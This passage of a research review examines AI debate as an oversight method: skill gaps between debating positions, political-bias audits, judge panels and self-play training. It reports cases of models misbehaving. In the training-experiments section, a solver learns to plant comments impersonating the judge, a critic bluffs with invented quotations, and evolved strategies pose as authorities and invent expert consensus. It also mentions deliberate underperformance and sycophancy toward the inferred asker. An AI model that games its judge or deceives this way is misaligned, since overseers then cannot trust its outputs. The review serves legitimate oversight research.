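The two probabilities don't have to add up to 1, because they come from separate runs. A gullible judge might believe whatever a consultant argues and give 0.9 both times, for an ASD of zero. But in a simultaneous debate between identical debaters, both runs produce the same kind of transcript, since one copy argues each side either way. The probabilities then add up to 1, and the ASD is the log-odds the judge assigns to the true answer.

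Unlike judge accuracy, ASD can reveal when a method provides no oversight. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues imagine a method called OpenTrust, in which the model picks an answer and the judge always believes it. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose which answer to defend on some grade-school maths problems, it chose the correct one over 90% of the time. OpenTrust would therefore look very accurate despite providing no oversight. Its ASD is zero because the model would score just as well by lying as by telling the truth.

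Their trial used 100 maths problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and various Claude and DeepSeek models as debaters. They calculated ASD from squared errors instead of logarithms, which gives a scale from −2 to 2:

| Method | ASD |
|---|---|
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Judge alone | 1.24 |
| One argument from one side | 1.23 |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 |

The row for the judge alone helps in studying a skill gap because it measures how strongly the judge favoured the true answer before reading any arguments. Subtracting it from the debate score removes much of the judge's lean and leaves the contribution of the arguments, which is between 0.13 and 0.19 here. Some lean may remain if the judge is also more charitable to arguments it agrees with.

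ASD cannot separate the truth advantage from a model's weakness at arguing falsehoods. In the earlier illustration, a truth advantage of 0.85 and a belief-linked skill gap of 0.6 give an ASD of 1.45 when the belief is correct and the judge is neutral. A truth advantage of 1.45 with no skill gap would give the same score. If a model became worse at defending wrong answers, the ASD would rise, and the debate would seem to reward honesty more than before.

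Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on current models being able to simulate honest and dishonest behaviour "reasonably well", which a position-linked gap would prevent. They also suggest looking at a method's worst ASD instead of its average, which would help if the worst scores came from questions where the model believes the wrong answer. In the illustration, the ASD on those questions falls to 0.25. Reporting ASD separately for questions the model gets right and wrong would test for the gap directly, although grade-school maths would supply few questions the model gets wrong.

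### Paired-prompt audits

A paired-prompt audit examines a model's writing without running a debate. The tester asks the model for the same kind of help on opposite sides of an issue, such as an essay for a policy and an essay against it, and a grader compares the two responses.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes an audit that used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The tasks included persuasive essays, stories, jokes and summaries of evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two responses in each pair were similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would get a low score. The grader separately recorded refusals and how often a response acknowledged the opposing view.

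| Model | Even-handedness score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Anthropic has since published higher scores for newer models. In April, *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gave 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. By October, the figure was 99% for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), published by The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run site. The site found no report of the number of pairs, the grader or the margin of error for that result.

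It also ran its own test on Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, with a grader from another company. The models were even-handed on 34 to 36 of 36 pairs. This result is encouraging but imprecise, since even 36 out of 36 is compatible with a true rate of about 90%.

A model that scores high in these audits is unlikely to have a crude skill gap, such as refusing to argue one side or writing much less for it. A high score is weaker evidence that the model would debate both sides equally well.

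An overall score can hide failures that are concentrated in a few topics. A score of 95% on 1,350 pairs leaves about 68 failures. With nine pairs per topic on average, those failures could cover every pair on seven topics. The overall score also doesn't show which side got the weaker response.

Anthropic's audit also differs from a debate in that nobody argues back. Anthropic notes that the audit covers only one response to one short prompt. GPT-4o's evasiveness about feminism showed mostly with people who disagreed with it, so an audit without an opponent might have missed it. A test closer to a debate would have the model write a rebuttal to a fixed speech from each side.

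The grader may also miss weak advocacy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of pairs and with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94%, while human graders in a similar test reached only 85% agreement. Graders can agree and still be wrong, especially if they share beliefs with the models they grade. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that when GPT-5 graded 250 prompts, it sometimes passed pairs in which one response sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked, which would probably lose a debate.

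The audit also has to account for system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. Anthropic tested Claude with the prompt from its own chatbot, which tells the model to be politically even-handed, and found that such prompts can change the results appreciably. Debate experimenters normally replace that prompt with debating instructions, so the audit should use those instructions too.

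OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a different kind of audit. It has about 500 questions, with each of 100 topics phrased in five ways, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. GPT-5 scored responses from 0 to 1 for five kinds of bias:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political language
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
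- covering one side of an issue more than the other
- refusing to answer without good reason

Among OpenAI's older models, o3 and GPT-4o had the worst scores, at 0.138 and 0.107. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Strongly worded liberal questions pulled the models away from neutrality more than strongly worded conservative ones did.

This audit measures which way a model leans by default. It counts uneven coverage as bias only if the user did not ask for one side, and a debater is always told to argue one side. A model could therefore get an excellent score from OpenAI's grader and still argue some positions much better than others.

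### Who the model thinks is asking

A model's answers also depend on who seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, asked six models standard political questions, changing only how the asker was introduced, and collected 30,990 responses.

Their main comparison used the 500 survey questions that most divided Democrats and Republicans. They counted how often a model's answer was closer to the typical Democratic answer than to the Republican one:

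| Asker | Answers closer to Democrats, range across models |
|---|---|
| No introduction | 70–77% |
| "As a progressive Democrat" | 85–93% |
| "As a conservative Republican" | 14–43% |

The shift to the right was about eight times as large as the shift to the left on Törnberg and Schimmel's distance measure. This may be partly because the models started well to the left and had less room to move further left.

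Törnberg and Schimmel suggest another reason, that models assume an asker who gives no introduction wants a liberal answer. On the 30 most partisan questions, they asked the models which answer the asker wanted to hear. With no introduction, the models picked the Democratic answer 75% of the time, compared with 87% for the progressive asker and 19% for the conservative one. When they asked the models to describe the likely asker, 94% of responses mentioned a researcher, pollster or academic. Telling the models that the asker was an academic auditor barely changed their answers.

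These experiments tested multiple-choice opinions, not arguments, but they matter for the crossed design because it depends on knowing what M and N believe. The beliefs that Carro and colleagues recorded were stable under rewording but might have changed depending on who was asking. An experimenter should classify a model as believing "safe" only if it gives that answer to several kinds of people. The forced choices between candidates in the midterm test would need the same check.

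The strength of a model's advocacy could also depend on its audience. A model might argue a conservative position half-heartedly for a supposed academic and vigorously for a supposed conservative. Törnberg and Schimmel recommend that auditors vary the asker's identity and report how much the results change. A debate experiment could do the same with the description of the judge. Any of these tests may miss a model that underperforms on purpose.

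### Asking the debaters or the readers

Prasad and Nguyen's main experiment suggests that debaters would give unreliable answers if asked whether one side is at a disadvantage, though asking them would take much less work. After each speech, their models privately bet between 0 and 100 on their own chance of winning. The average bet was 72.9 after the opening speeches and 83.3 after the closing ones. In 61.7% of debates, both sides' final bets were 75 or higher.

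The models were also overconfident when they debated copies of themselves. Prasad and Nguyen told them that the opponent was equally capable, yet the average bet rose from 64.1 to 75.2. When the models were told that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, the average bet still rose from 50.0 to 57.1. Asking them to consider why the opponent might win limited the rise to about 3 points, but the average bet stayed around 70.

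A debater that expects to win from either side will not report that its position is the weak one. The difference between a model's bets on its two positions might still be informative, since equal overconfidence in both positions would cancel out. An easy first test would be whether the opposition, which won about 70% of Prasad and Nguyen's debates, also bet more than the proposition.

Unaided readers are not much better at noticing imbalance. In *Differential Bias*, Palomino, Potthast and colleagues (2022) showed people two short texts on the same topic, each made of four arguments for or against a proposal. One text might have two arguments on each side while the other had all four on one side. The readers had to say which text was more one-sided, or that the two were equally one-sided.

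| Help given to readers | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 38% |
| Labelled each argument as for or against | 64% |
| Training, but no labelling | 58% |
| Training and labelling | 74% |

With three possible answers, guessing would be right about 33% of the time, so unaided readers did barely better than chance. Some of the improvement in the second row may also come from practice, because those readers had already done the harder versions of the task.

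The readers only had to notice how many arguments each side had. In a debate, both sides usually get the same number of speeches and the same word limit, and a skill gap affects how good the arguments are. A difference in quality is probably harder to see, and is also harder to separate from the strength of the case. A reader who notices that the speech for "harmful" is thin can't easily tell whether the debater left out good evidence or had none.

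Harrison (2025) describes a Stanford study in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in popular models' answers on contentious topics. But participants were judging the models' default answers, not how well the models argued an assigned side.

Labelling helped in the 2022 study, which suggests that readers would be more useful labelling a debate than judging which side argued better. An experimenter could have them mark each claim and record whether it had evidence and whether the opponent answered it. Comparing those counts for M and N on the same position would show what the weaker advocate was failing to do.

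## Can changes to the debate procedure reduce the gap?

Some changes to the debate procedure should, in principle, reduce a skill gap between debaters arguing different positions. But the main experiments on these changes measured how well judges did, not the size of the gap, and judges can improve without the gap shrinking.

A developer could let debaters choose their positions, give each position to a model that believes it, help the weaker side, correct the verdict, or add judges. (Requiring accurate claims is another option, but it works only if the model knows which claims are accurate.)

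### Letting debaters choose their positions

The original proposal let debaters choose their own answers so that nobody had to lie. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) studied a partial version of this called open debate. One debater, the protagonist, defends the answer the model gives when asked directly, and the other has to defend the opposite answer. Both debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is now very old, and the judges were the same model or weaker ones.

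For open debate, Kenton and colleagues reused debates with assigned answers and labelled one debater in each as the protagonist. The arguments were therefore unchanged, and the second debater still defended an answer that the model rejected. Open debate in this form cannot reduce a skill gap, but it does show how useful a possibly reluctant opponent is. Compared with judges in open consultancy, where nobody objects, judges in open debate were much more accurate when the model had chosen the wrong answer and somewhat less accurate when it had chosen the right one.

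Judges in open debate were also more accurate when the protagonist was right than when it was wrong. This could be because the model argues better for what it believes, but there are other possible explanations. The protagonist chose correctly on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task, and the questions it got wrong were probably harder. The judges may also have shared some of the model's mistakes.

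In their May 2026 experiments, Elasky and colleagues let both participants choose their positions. A proposer wrote a solution to a programming problem or an abstract puzzle, and a critic, a copy of the same model, decided whether to agree with it. Both could win if the solution was correct and the critic said so. The judge then labelled the solution correct or incorrect. Elasky and colleagues scored the judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't do well by approving everything.

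Debate beat open consultancy by 14.0 to 15.7 points in three of five pairings of debater and judge, and made no measurable difference in the other two. One of the three gains shrank to 7.3 points with a simpler judge prompt. Debate helped when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and when the judge checked the critic's objections for itself. In one successful pairing, replacing the judge with a model as strong as the critic cut the gain from 14.0 points to 3.3.

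*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) describes a case where a willing critic changed the judge's verdict. The task was to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The proposer's program rejected totals below n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge worked through the sample inputs and approved the program. After the critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge tried three nodes with a total of 3, saw that the minimum was 5, and rejected the program.

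Nobody would have raised this objection if the critic had agreed with the proposer. Depending on the pairing, critics wrongly endorsed between 7% and 20% of all solutions, or 22% to 53% of the incorrect ones. When Elasky and colleagues had a model review these mistakes, at least 85% showed the critic accepting the proposer's framing of the problem instead of checking it.

Free choice can therefore leave a position with no advocate instead of a reluctant one. If a model believes that the food additive is safe, both copies may choose "safe", and the judge will hear nothing in favour of "harmful". Judges may not make up for the missing arguments themselves. In the three pairings where debate helped, the judges' scores were within 3 points of the critics', which suggests that the judges adopted many of the critics' errors along with their insights. One of the weaker judges did its own checking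 in 82% of its correct verdicts after consultancy, but in only 31% after debate.

A developer could combine the two approaches by letting both debaters choose their positions, then running a second debate with an assigned opponent whenever they agree. With these critics, 68% to 82% of solutions would need a second debate. The assigned opponent might argue half-heartedly, but the 2024 results suggest that this is still better than no opposition.

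### Giving each position to a model that believes it

Using two models with opposite beliefs avoids both problems, because every position has an advocate and neither advocate has to be insincere. In the earlier crossed example, "safe" won about 72% of debates between two copies of M, which believed "safe". If N, which believed "harmful", argues for "harmful" instead, the belief advantage of 0.43 in log-odds disappears and "safe" wins about 63%. The remaining advantage for "safe" comes from the evidence, the judge, and any weakness that M and N share.

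The drawback is that the debaters are no longer copies of one model, so one may be better overall. A 100-point Elo lead for M would add 0.58, more than the 0.43 that the new arrangement removed.

Swapping sides and averaging the log-odds from the two debates can remove the overall skill gap, because M's greater skill helps "harmful" in the second debate and belief still favours neither debater. This takes twice as many debates and assumes that belief affects both models equally. If sincerity helps M by 0.6 and N by 0.2, the average still favours "safe" by 0.2.

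Finding an N may be impossible. If every capable model thinks the additive is safe, none will argue "harmful" sincerely, and a shared mistake would do the most damage in these cases. A developer could train a copy of M on documents that favour "harmful", but the copy might then repeat false claims from those documents. A human expert could argue the position instead, though this risks a large overall skill gap.

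None of the three experiments tested matched advocates. Kenton and colleagues, Elasky and colleagues, and Carro and colleagues all used two copies of one model in their main debates. The case for matched advocates therefore rests on the arithmetic above and on the assumption that belief and skill add together.

### Helping the weaker side

A developer who knows that a model argues poorly for the answer "harmful" could give that side more attempts at each argument and keep the most persuasive one. Khan and colleagues gave both debaters 16 attempts in their human experiments, but there is no technical reason to give both sides the same number.

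The closest test is the 2024 tournament that Kenton and colleagues used to calculate Elo ratings. One debater wrote four versions of each argument while its opponents wrote one, and this seemed to raise its rating, which suggests that giving one side extra attempts can change verdicts. However, the debater got extra attempts whichever answer it defended, so the tournament did not test whether they close a gap between positions. Giving both sides four attempts did not significantly improve judge accuracy.

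Extra drafts help only if the model sometimes writes the missing argument. If 5% of its drafts mention the decisive study on the additive, there is a 56% chance that at least one of 16 will. If only 1 draft in 1,000 does, the chance is 1.6%. The result also depends on which model picks the best draft. Kenton and colleagues had the debater model choose among its own drafts, and a model that tends to avoid arguing "harmful" might pick a draft that hedges.

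Extra length is a riskier kind of help because AI judges tend to favour longer arguments. A higher word limit could win votes for "harmful" without improving the case for it. Extra rounds may do very little. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round and three. Elasky and colleagues found that removing the rebuttals left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged in the three pairings where debate helped. But both experiments changed the number of rounds for both sides, so they did not test giving extra rounds to one side only.

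Letting the weaker side speak last would give it the benefit of the order effect. Kenton and colleagues found that judges were about equally accurate after sequential and simultaneous debates, but speaking last may still help a debater. If the correct side speaks last in half of the debates, an advantage for the last speaker can raise accuracy in that half and lower it in the other, with little effect on the average.

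All of these measures require the developer to know which side is weaker and by how much. Too much help creates a gap in the opposite direction. If the case for "harmful" looks weak because the evidence for it is weak, helping that side makes a wrong answer more likely to win.

### Correcting the verdict

A developer could change what counts as a win instead of changing the debate. If the debate unfairly favors the answer the model believes, the judge could require stronger evidence before accepting that answer. This means subtracting the measured advantage from the answer's log-odds.

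The measured advantage may wrongly include the truth advantage. In the earlier illustration, the truth advantage was 0.85, the model argued better for its beliefs by 0.6, and those beliefs were right on 90% of questions. A developer without an answer key would see the believed answer win about 77% of debates, a lead of 1.22 in log-odds. Most of that lead exists because the believed answer is usually true.

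| Amount subtracted from the believed answer | Accuracy when the belief is right | Accuracy when the belief is wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 81% | 56% | 79% |
| 0.6 (the skill gap) | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 1.22 (the whole lead) | 56% | 81% | 58% |

Subtracting the whole lead makes judges good at catching the model's mistakes, but almost useless on the other 90% of questions. Even the exact correction lowers overall accuracy from 79% to 70%, because the skill gap usually pushed judges towards the right answer. Matched advocates would have the same effect if they removed the gap completely. A developer might still accept lower overall accuracy to catch more of the model's mistakes.

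Nobody yet knows how to divide a real lead in this way. In the 2024 tournament, all five debaters were rated higher when arguing for the correct answer. Kenton and colleagues point out that honesty training may have hampered the models when they argued for the wrong answer. A crossed design could estimate how much of the lead comes from such a skill gap, but only for topics on which two models disagree.

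*Can we trust the judge?* proposes modelling human judges in debate with signal detection theory, which separates how well people tell two things apart from how readily they choose one of them. A good correction would change only how readily judges choose one answer. But the technique needs questions with known answers, and a tendency to choose "safe" could still come from either the judge or the debaters.

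*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a proposal from the UK's AI Security Institute, addresses errors by human judges without measuring the direction of the bias. In the proposed debate, Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob tries to refute it. Bob may overwrite the judges' answers to a small share of possible questions. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that holds up even when that share of the answers is wrong, whichever questions are affected.

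The drawback is that Alice loses some true statements because their support is too fragile. The developer also has to decide which questions the share refers to. Human judges might be wrong on only 1% of ordinary questions, but trained debaters could steer the argument towards unusual questions that are mostly in that 1%. The proposal is purely theoretical, and it assumes that Bob uses his power well. If Bob is reluctant to argue that the additive is harmful, he may leave in place the mistaken answers that make it look safe.

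### Using several judges

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues tested panels of judges in a study with 507 human judgments across five experiments. They combined individual verdicts either by majority vote or by a vote that gave confident judges more weight.

| Human judges | Accuracy before the debate | Accuracy after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
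| Weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |

All three improvements were statistically significant, but most of the gain came from the debate rather than the voting. Carro and colleagues formed the votes by regrouping existing verdicts from two of their experiments. Individual judges in those experiments were right 61.3% of the time after the debate. A majority vote raised that by about 1 percentage point, and a weighted vote by about 4.

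Weighting judgments by confidence probably helped because confident judges were more often right. People who were at least 75% confident after the debate were right 74% of the time. Having human panels discuss the debate did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

Panels of weaker AI judges showed no reliable gain from either kind of vote. With three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, each told what to believe beforehand, the accuracy of a weighted vote rose from 52.5% before the debate to 55.3% after it. Seven copies did not do significantly better than three. Requiring three copies to reach a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%, mostly because panels whose majority started with the correct view gave it up during deliberation.

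As mentioned earlier, outnumbered judges with the correct view gave way more often than wrong ones in uniform panels, where every judge was the same model, but less often in diverse panels. The pattern held at both panel sizes:

| Panel | Correct minority judges who gave way | Wrong minority judges who gave way |
|---|---|---|
| Three judges, uniform | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven judges, uniform | 16.5% | 8.6% |
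| Three judges, diverse | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges, diverse | 11.1% | 27.8% |

The effect of diversity was clear with seven judges but not statistically significant with three. Discussion raised the accuracy of diverse seven-judge panels from 58.3% to 64.3%.

The diverse panels mixed five models and also gave the judges different demographic personas, so it is unclear which kind of diversity explains the result. Carro and colleagues did not test voting in diverse panels. Testing this would be an obvious next step because voting worked better than discussion for people.

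The idea of using juries comes partly from worries about judge hacking, in which debaters learn to exploit a judge's biases. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues name biased judgement as one of five bottlenecks in human supervision. In a theoretical paper, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue that judges' systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that diverse juries might reduce this risk. According to Carro and colleagues, the three also predict that larger panels won't help if the members share a bias, which fits the results from the uniform panels.

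Juries address the part of the problem that comes from the judge. If one judge favours "safe" and another favours "harmful", a vote can cancel out their biases. But every judge reads the same transcript, so if the debater for "harmful" left out its best evidence, they will all miss it. If a skill gap has reduced each judge's accuracy to 43%, as in the earlier example, a majority of three independent judges will be right about 40% of the time, and a majority of seven about 35%.

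Carro and colleagues did not measure a gap in advocacy skill between positions. A diverse panel might partly compensate for such a gap if a member knew the missing evidence and raised it in discussion. That is less likely when the judges know much less than the debaters, which is the situation debate is meant for.

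## Does training debaters to win narrow or widen the gap?

Instead of changing the debate procedure, a developer could train the model to win debates and hope that it learns to argue its weak positions better. Nobody has tested this directly. Carro and colleagues reviewed the debate-training experiments in October 2026 and listed effects on judge accuracy, mathematical accuracy and reward hacking, but none on differences in skill between positions. The experiments do contain some indirect evidence, some of which suggests that training narrows the gap and some that it widens it.

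### How self-play training works

In self-play training, one model plays both debaters, and the judge's verdict determines its reward. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes one of the simplest versions. The model wrote one argument for each of two answers, and the judge scored both answers. The argument for the higher-scoring answer earned the difference between the scores, and the other argument lost the same amount. Training then made the model more likely to write arguments like the winner and less likely to write ones like the loser.

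Training debaters to win plausibly narrows a position-linked gap. Suppose "harmful" wins only 30% of debates about the food additive because the model hedges when arguing that side. Hedging loses debates, so training should discourage it. The model already argues "safe" well, so it has less to learn there.

The case for widening is that a model learns only from arguments it actually produces. Suppose "harmful" wins just 2% of debates, and the training algorithm samples eight arguments for it and reinforces those that did better than average. All eight will lose about 85% of the time, which leaves nothing to reinforce. If "harmful" won 30% of debates, all eight would lose only 6% of the time. (Buhl and colleagues' exploration guarantees are meant to rule out this kind of problem.)

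However, the stronger side also gets little training signal. If "harmful" loses 98% of debates, "safe" wins 98%, so eight arguments for "safe" will usually all win, and comparing them provides little information. An algorithm that compares arguments for the same side would therefore tend to preserve a large gap rather than widen it. Widening is more likely if the algorithm reinforces every winning argument, however predictable the win. It is also more likely if debaters choose their own answers, because a model that wins more often with "safe" will choose it more often and get less practice at arguing "harmful".

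Even a well-designed reward doesn't guarantee that the model finds the better arguments. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained Llama models with only 1 billion parameters in prover-estimator debate, using rewards that followed the theory closely. The models settled into degenerate strategies instead of truthful ones, though a more capable model might do better.

### Training on assigned answers

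In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to debate questions about short stories that the judge could not read. One debater defended the correct answer and the other defended the most tempting wrong one. For the judge, they fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo on human verdicts.

The researchers first trained the model on transcripts of debates by people and by GPT-4-Turbo, then had it debate itself. At each turn, one debater wrote two alternative speeches for its side. The researchers continued the debate from each speech and trained the model to prefer the one that left the judge more confident in that side. They did this twice, each time adding 7,512 pairs of speeches drawn from both sides of 1,252 questions.

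Judge accuracy in self-play rose by 4 percentage points. The starting model won an estimated 31% of debates against the other versions, and the fully trained one won 67%. The fully trained model also quoted almost twice as many words from the stories. An untrained GPT-4o judge produced very similar win rates for the different versions, which suggests the model had learned more than how to please one judge. The model is very old, but this is one of the few results on training with assigned answers.

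Comparing two speeches for the same side helps when one position is harder to argue. A speech for "harmful" competes only with another speech for "harmful", so the model can learn from the better one even if both lose the debate.

But the strength of the training signal depends on how researchers convert the judge's confidence into a reward. Arnesen and colleagues used the confidence itself, so raising it from 40% to 60% counts four times as much as raising it from 5% to 10%. In log-odds, the two improvements are nearly equal, at 0.81 and 0.75. A log-odds reward would therefore put more weight on positions the judge seldom accepts than plain confidence does. In an early test, a model trained on log-odds won 42% of debates against one trained on plain confidence. That result averages over both sides, though, so the log-odds model could still have been better at arguing the weaker positions.

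They came closest to measuring a gap when they analyzed question difficulty. They asked the starting model which answer it would rather defend, and it picked the correct one 66% of the time. The judge was right in 82.5% of debates on those questions and 65.7% of debates on the rest, or 1.55 and 0.65 in log-odds. If the groups differed only because the model argued better for the answer it preferred, the truth advantage would be 1.10 and the skill gap 0.45, about 78 Elo points. The real gap is probably smaller, since harder questions and mistakes the model shares with the judge could explain part of the difference.

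Stronger debaters led to significantly higher judge accuracy in both groups. This is mildly encouraging, because if training had only made the model better at defending the answers it already preferred, accuracy would have fallen on the questions it got wrong. But the gap could still have grown along with the truth advantage. We would need to compare the gains in the two groups to know whether the gap shrank.

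Radhakrishnan's 2023 update for Anthropic measures skill by side more directly, plotting debaters' Elo ratings over training separately for correct and incorrect answers. But the plot doesn't separate answers a model believes from those it doesn't, and Radhakrishnan draws no conclusion about whether the two sides moved closer together. The update does report that Elo differences between debaters seriously affected judge accuracy, and that a judge trained alongside the debaters handled these differences better.

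### Training a proposer and a critic

Kenton and colleagues did not assign answers in their 2026 experiment on mathematics problems. The solver, Alice, and the critic, Bob, were the same Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and did not change during training.

The aim was to reduce reward hacking, where a model learns to fool the judge instead of doing the task. Without a critic, Alice learned to add comments that impersonated the judge or Bob. By 60% of the way through training, almost every solution contained them. Alice's rewards kept rising while accuracy fell.

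Kenton and colleagues also tested a weakened judge, which could not reason before answering and had to keep its answer under 50 words.

| What the judge read | Standard judge | Weakened judge |
|---|---|---|
| Solution only | Accuracy peaked at 72.6%, then declined | Alice learned to fool the judge fastest |
| Solution and critique | Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and held up | Better than no critique, but much less robust than with the standard judge |
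| Solution, critique and rebuttal | No advantage over a critique alone | Best of the three, with accuracy close to that of the standard judge with a critique |

Training Alice directly on the correct answers gave a peak accuracy of 77.3%. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the accuracy gap between training with the judge alone and training on the correct answers.

Bob could easily sway the weakened judge. When Alice could not reply, he mostly bluffed, inventing quotations or falsely claiming that she had misread the problem. When she could reply, she used capital letters and made accusations of her own, but the judge still paid more attention to the mathematics and made better decisions.

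Kenton and colleagues saw Alice's accuracy collapse in the early runs without word limits, so even the standard judge was vulnerable. They also discuss a concurrent experiment that trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on easier mathematics problems with a weaker judge. The proposer became more accurate in that experiment too, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections.

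Bob's advantage depends on his role as critic, so it isn't clear evidence of a position-linked gap. But the results show that two sides sharing weights can still become unbalanced during training. If one side has an easier way to exploit the judge, training can make that side much stronger. A judge that readily believes health warnings might give the "harmful" side such an advantage, even if the model started out worse at arguing it.

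The experiment also gives some reason to expect training to reduce reluctance. Bob often conceded early in training but rarely did later, even though his usual instructions told him to confirm correct solutions. In another test, Kenton and colleagues told Alice to give wrong answers, and she learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems correctly. A habit of hedging on one position might disappear in the same way if it lowers the model's reward. But a habit from earlier training could be harder to overcome than an instruction in a prompt, and Kenton and colleagues call their test relatively mild.

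A willing debater can still be unpersuasive. When Kenton and colleagues trained Bob with an answer key, it learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones reasonably well. When they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the right verdict, it improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were too hard to change or too noisy. So a model might stop hedging about "harmful", have the relevant evidence, and still be slow to learn how to present it.

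It is unclear whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated training by sampling many solutions and critiques and selecting the ones that did best with the judge. Adding a critic often made the selected solutions more accurate, but selecting the strongest critiques as well made no clear difference. Kenton and colleagues, however, consider it essential to train both players, because their early runs with a critic that did not learn did no better than training without a critic.

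If Arcadia Alignment is right, a developer could use a fixed critic whose beliefs differ from the proposer's. But its main experiments covered only 28 problems, and selection can only find arguments the model already writes. The results are therefore little evidence of whether training could teach a model to make arguments for "harmful" that it almost never makes now.

### Selecting persuasive strategies

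Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, left the model's weights alone and evolved its debating instructions. They began with 35 instructions in seven families, including rationality, emotional appeal and deception. In each of 20 generations, the instructions competed in debates about short stories. The researchers dropped the lower half of each family and had a model write new variants of the rest. (In a deliberately inept family, they kept the losers instead.)

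Judges were more accurate when debaters used higher-rated instructions, with a correlation of 0.89 in one set of debates with a 7-billion-parameter model. But selection for winning also favoured deception. In an example run, rational strategies led for most of the 20 generations before deceptive ones overtook them in the last two. The surviving deceptive instructions were to pose as a leading authority and emphasise a broad consensus among experts.

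A debater can invent a consensus for "safe" as easily as for "harmful", so tricks like this need not widen the gap between positions. They could instead shrink the advantage of arguing for the true answer by making the evidence matter less. The gap would widen if the model invented a consensus for one position but not for the other.

Reedi and colleagues had the data to compare the sides, because in each match a strategy argued for both the correct and the incorrect answer, and spoke both first and second. But they combined all four results into one score, which hides any difference between the sides.

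### A before-and-after test

Measuring the effect of training on a position-linked gap would take four steps:

1. Before training, record the model's prior beliefs, as Carro and colleagues did in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*. Include questions on which the belief is known to be wrong.
2. Have the model argue both positions on each question against a fixed opponent, in front of a judge that plays no part in the training.
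3. Train the model with self-play.
4. Repeat the debates with the same questions, opponent and judge.

The strength of each case and the judge's lean stay the same, so they can't explain a change in the gap by themselves. The experimenter should use the beliefs recorded before training, because training might change them too.

Win rates alone could give the wrong answer. Suppose these were the results:

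| | Wins arguing for its belief | Wins arguing against its belief | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 40% | 20 | 0.81 |
| After training | 90% | 80% | 10 | 0.81 |

The gap hasn't changed in log-odds, although the difference in win rates has halved. The model has become much better than its fixed opponent on both sides, which pushes both win rates towards 100%. A stronger opponent after training would keep the win rates in a more informative range, but the untrained model would have to face it too.

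Better debaters may also gain a larger advantage from arguing for the correct answer, as Khan and colleagues found. If training increases this truth advantage, the gap would appear to widen on questions where the model's belief is right and narrow on questions where it is wrong. The experimenter should therefore calculate the change in log-odds separately for the two groups of questions and average the results, which cancels out the growth in the truth advantage if it is equal in both.

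An easier first step would be to compare judge accuracy at the start and end of Arnesen and colleagues' training, separately for questions the model got right and questions it got wrong. They tested 433 questions. With one debate per question at each stage, and treating the two stages as independent, the smallest change this comparison could reliably detect is about 0.46 in log-odds. Since the gap was at most about 0.45 by the rough estimate above, the comparison could easily miss a halving of the gap. A useful test would need several times as many questions.

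The questions should also include topics absent from training. A model trained to debate mathematics or short stories might learn to attack any solution or quote more evidence, but still hedge when it has to argue that feminism has gone too far.
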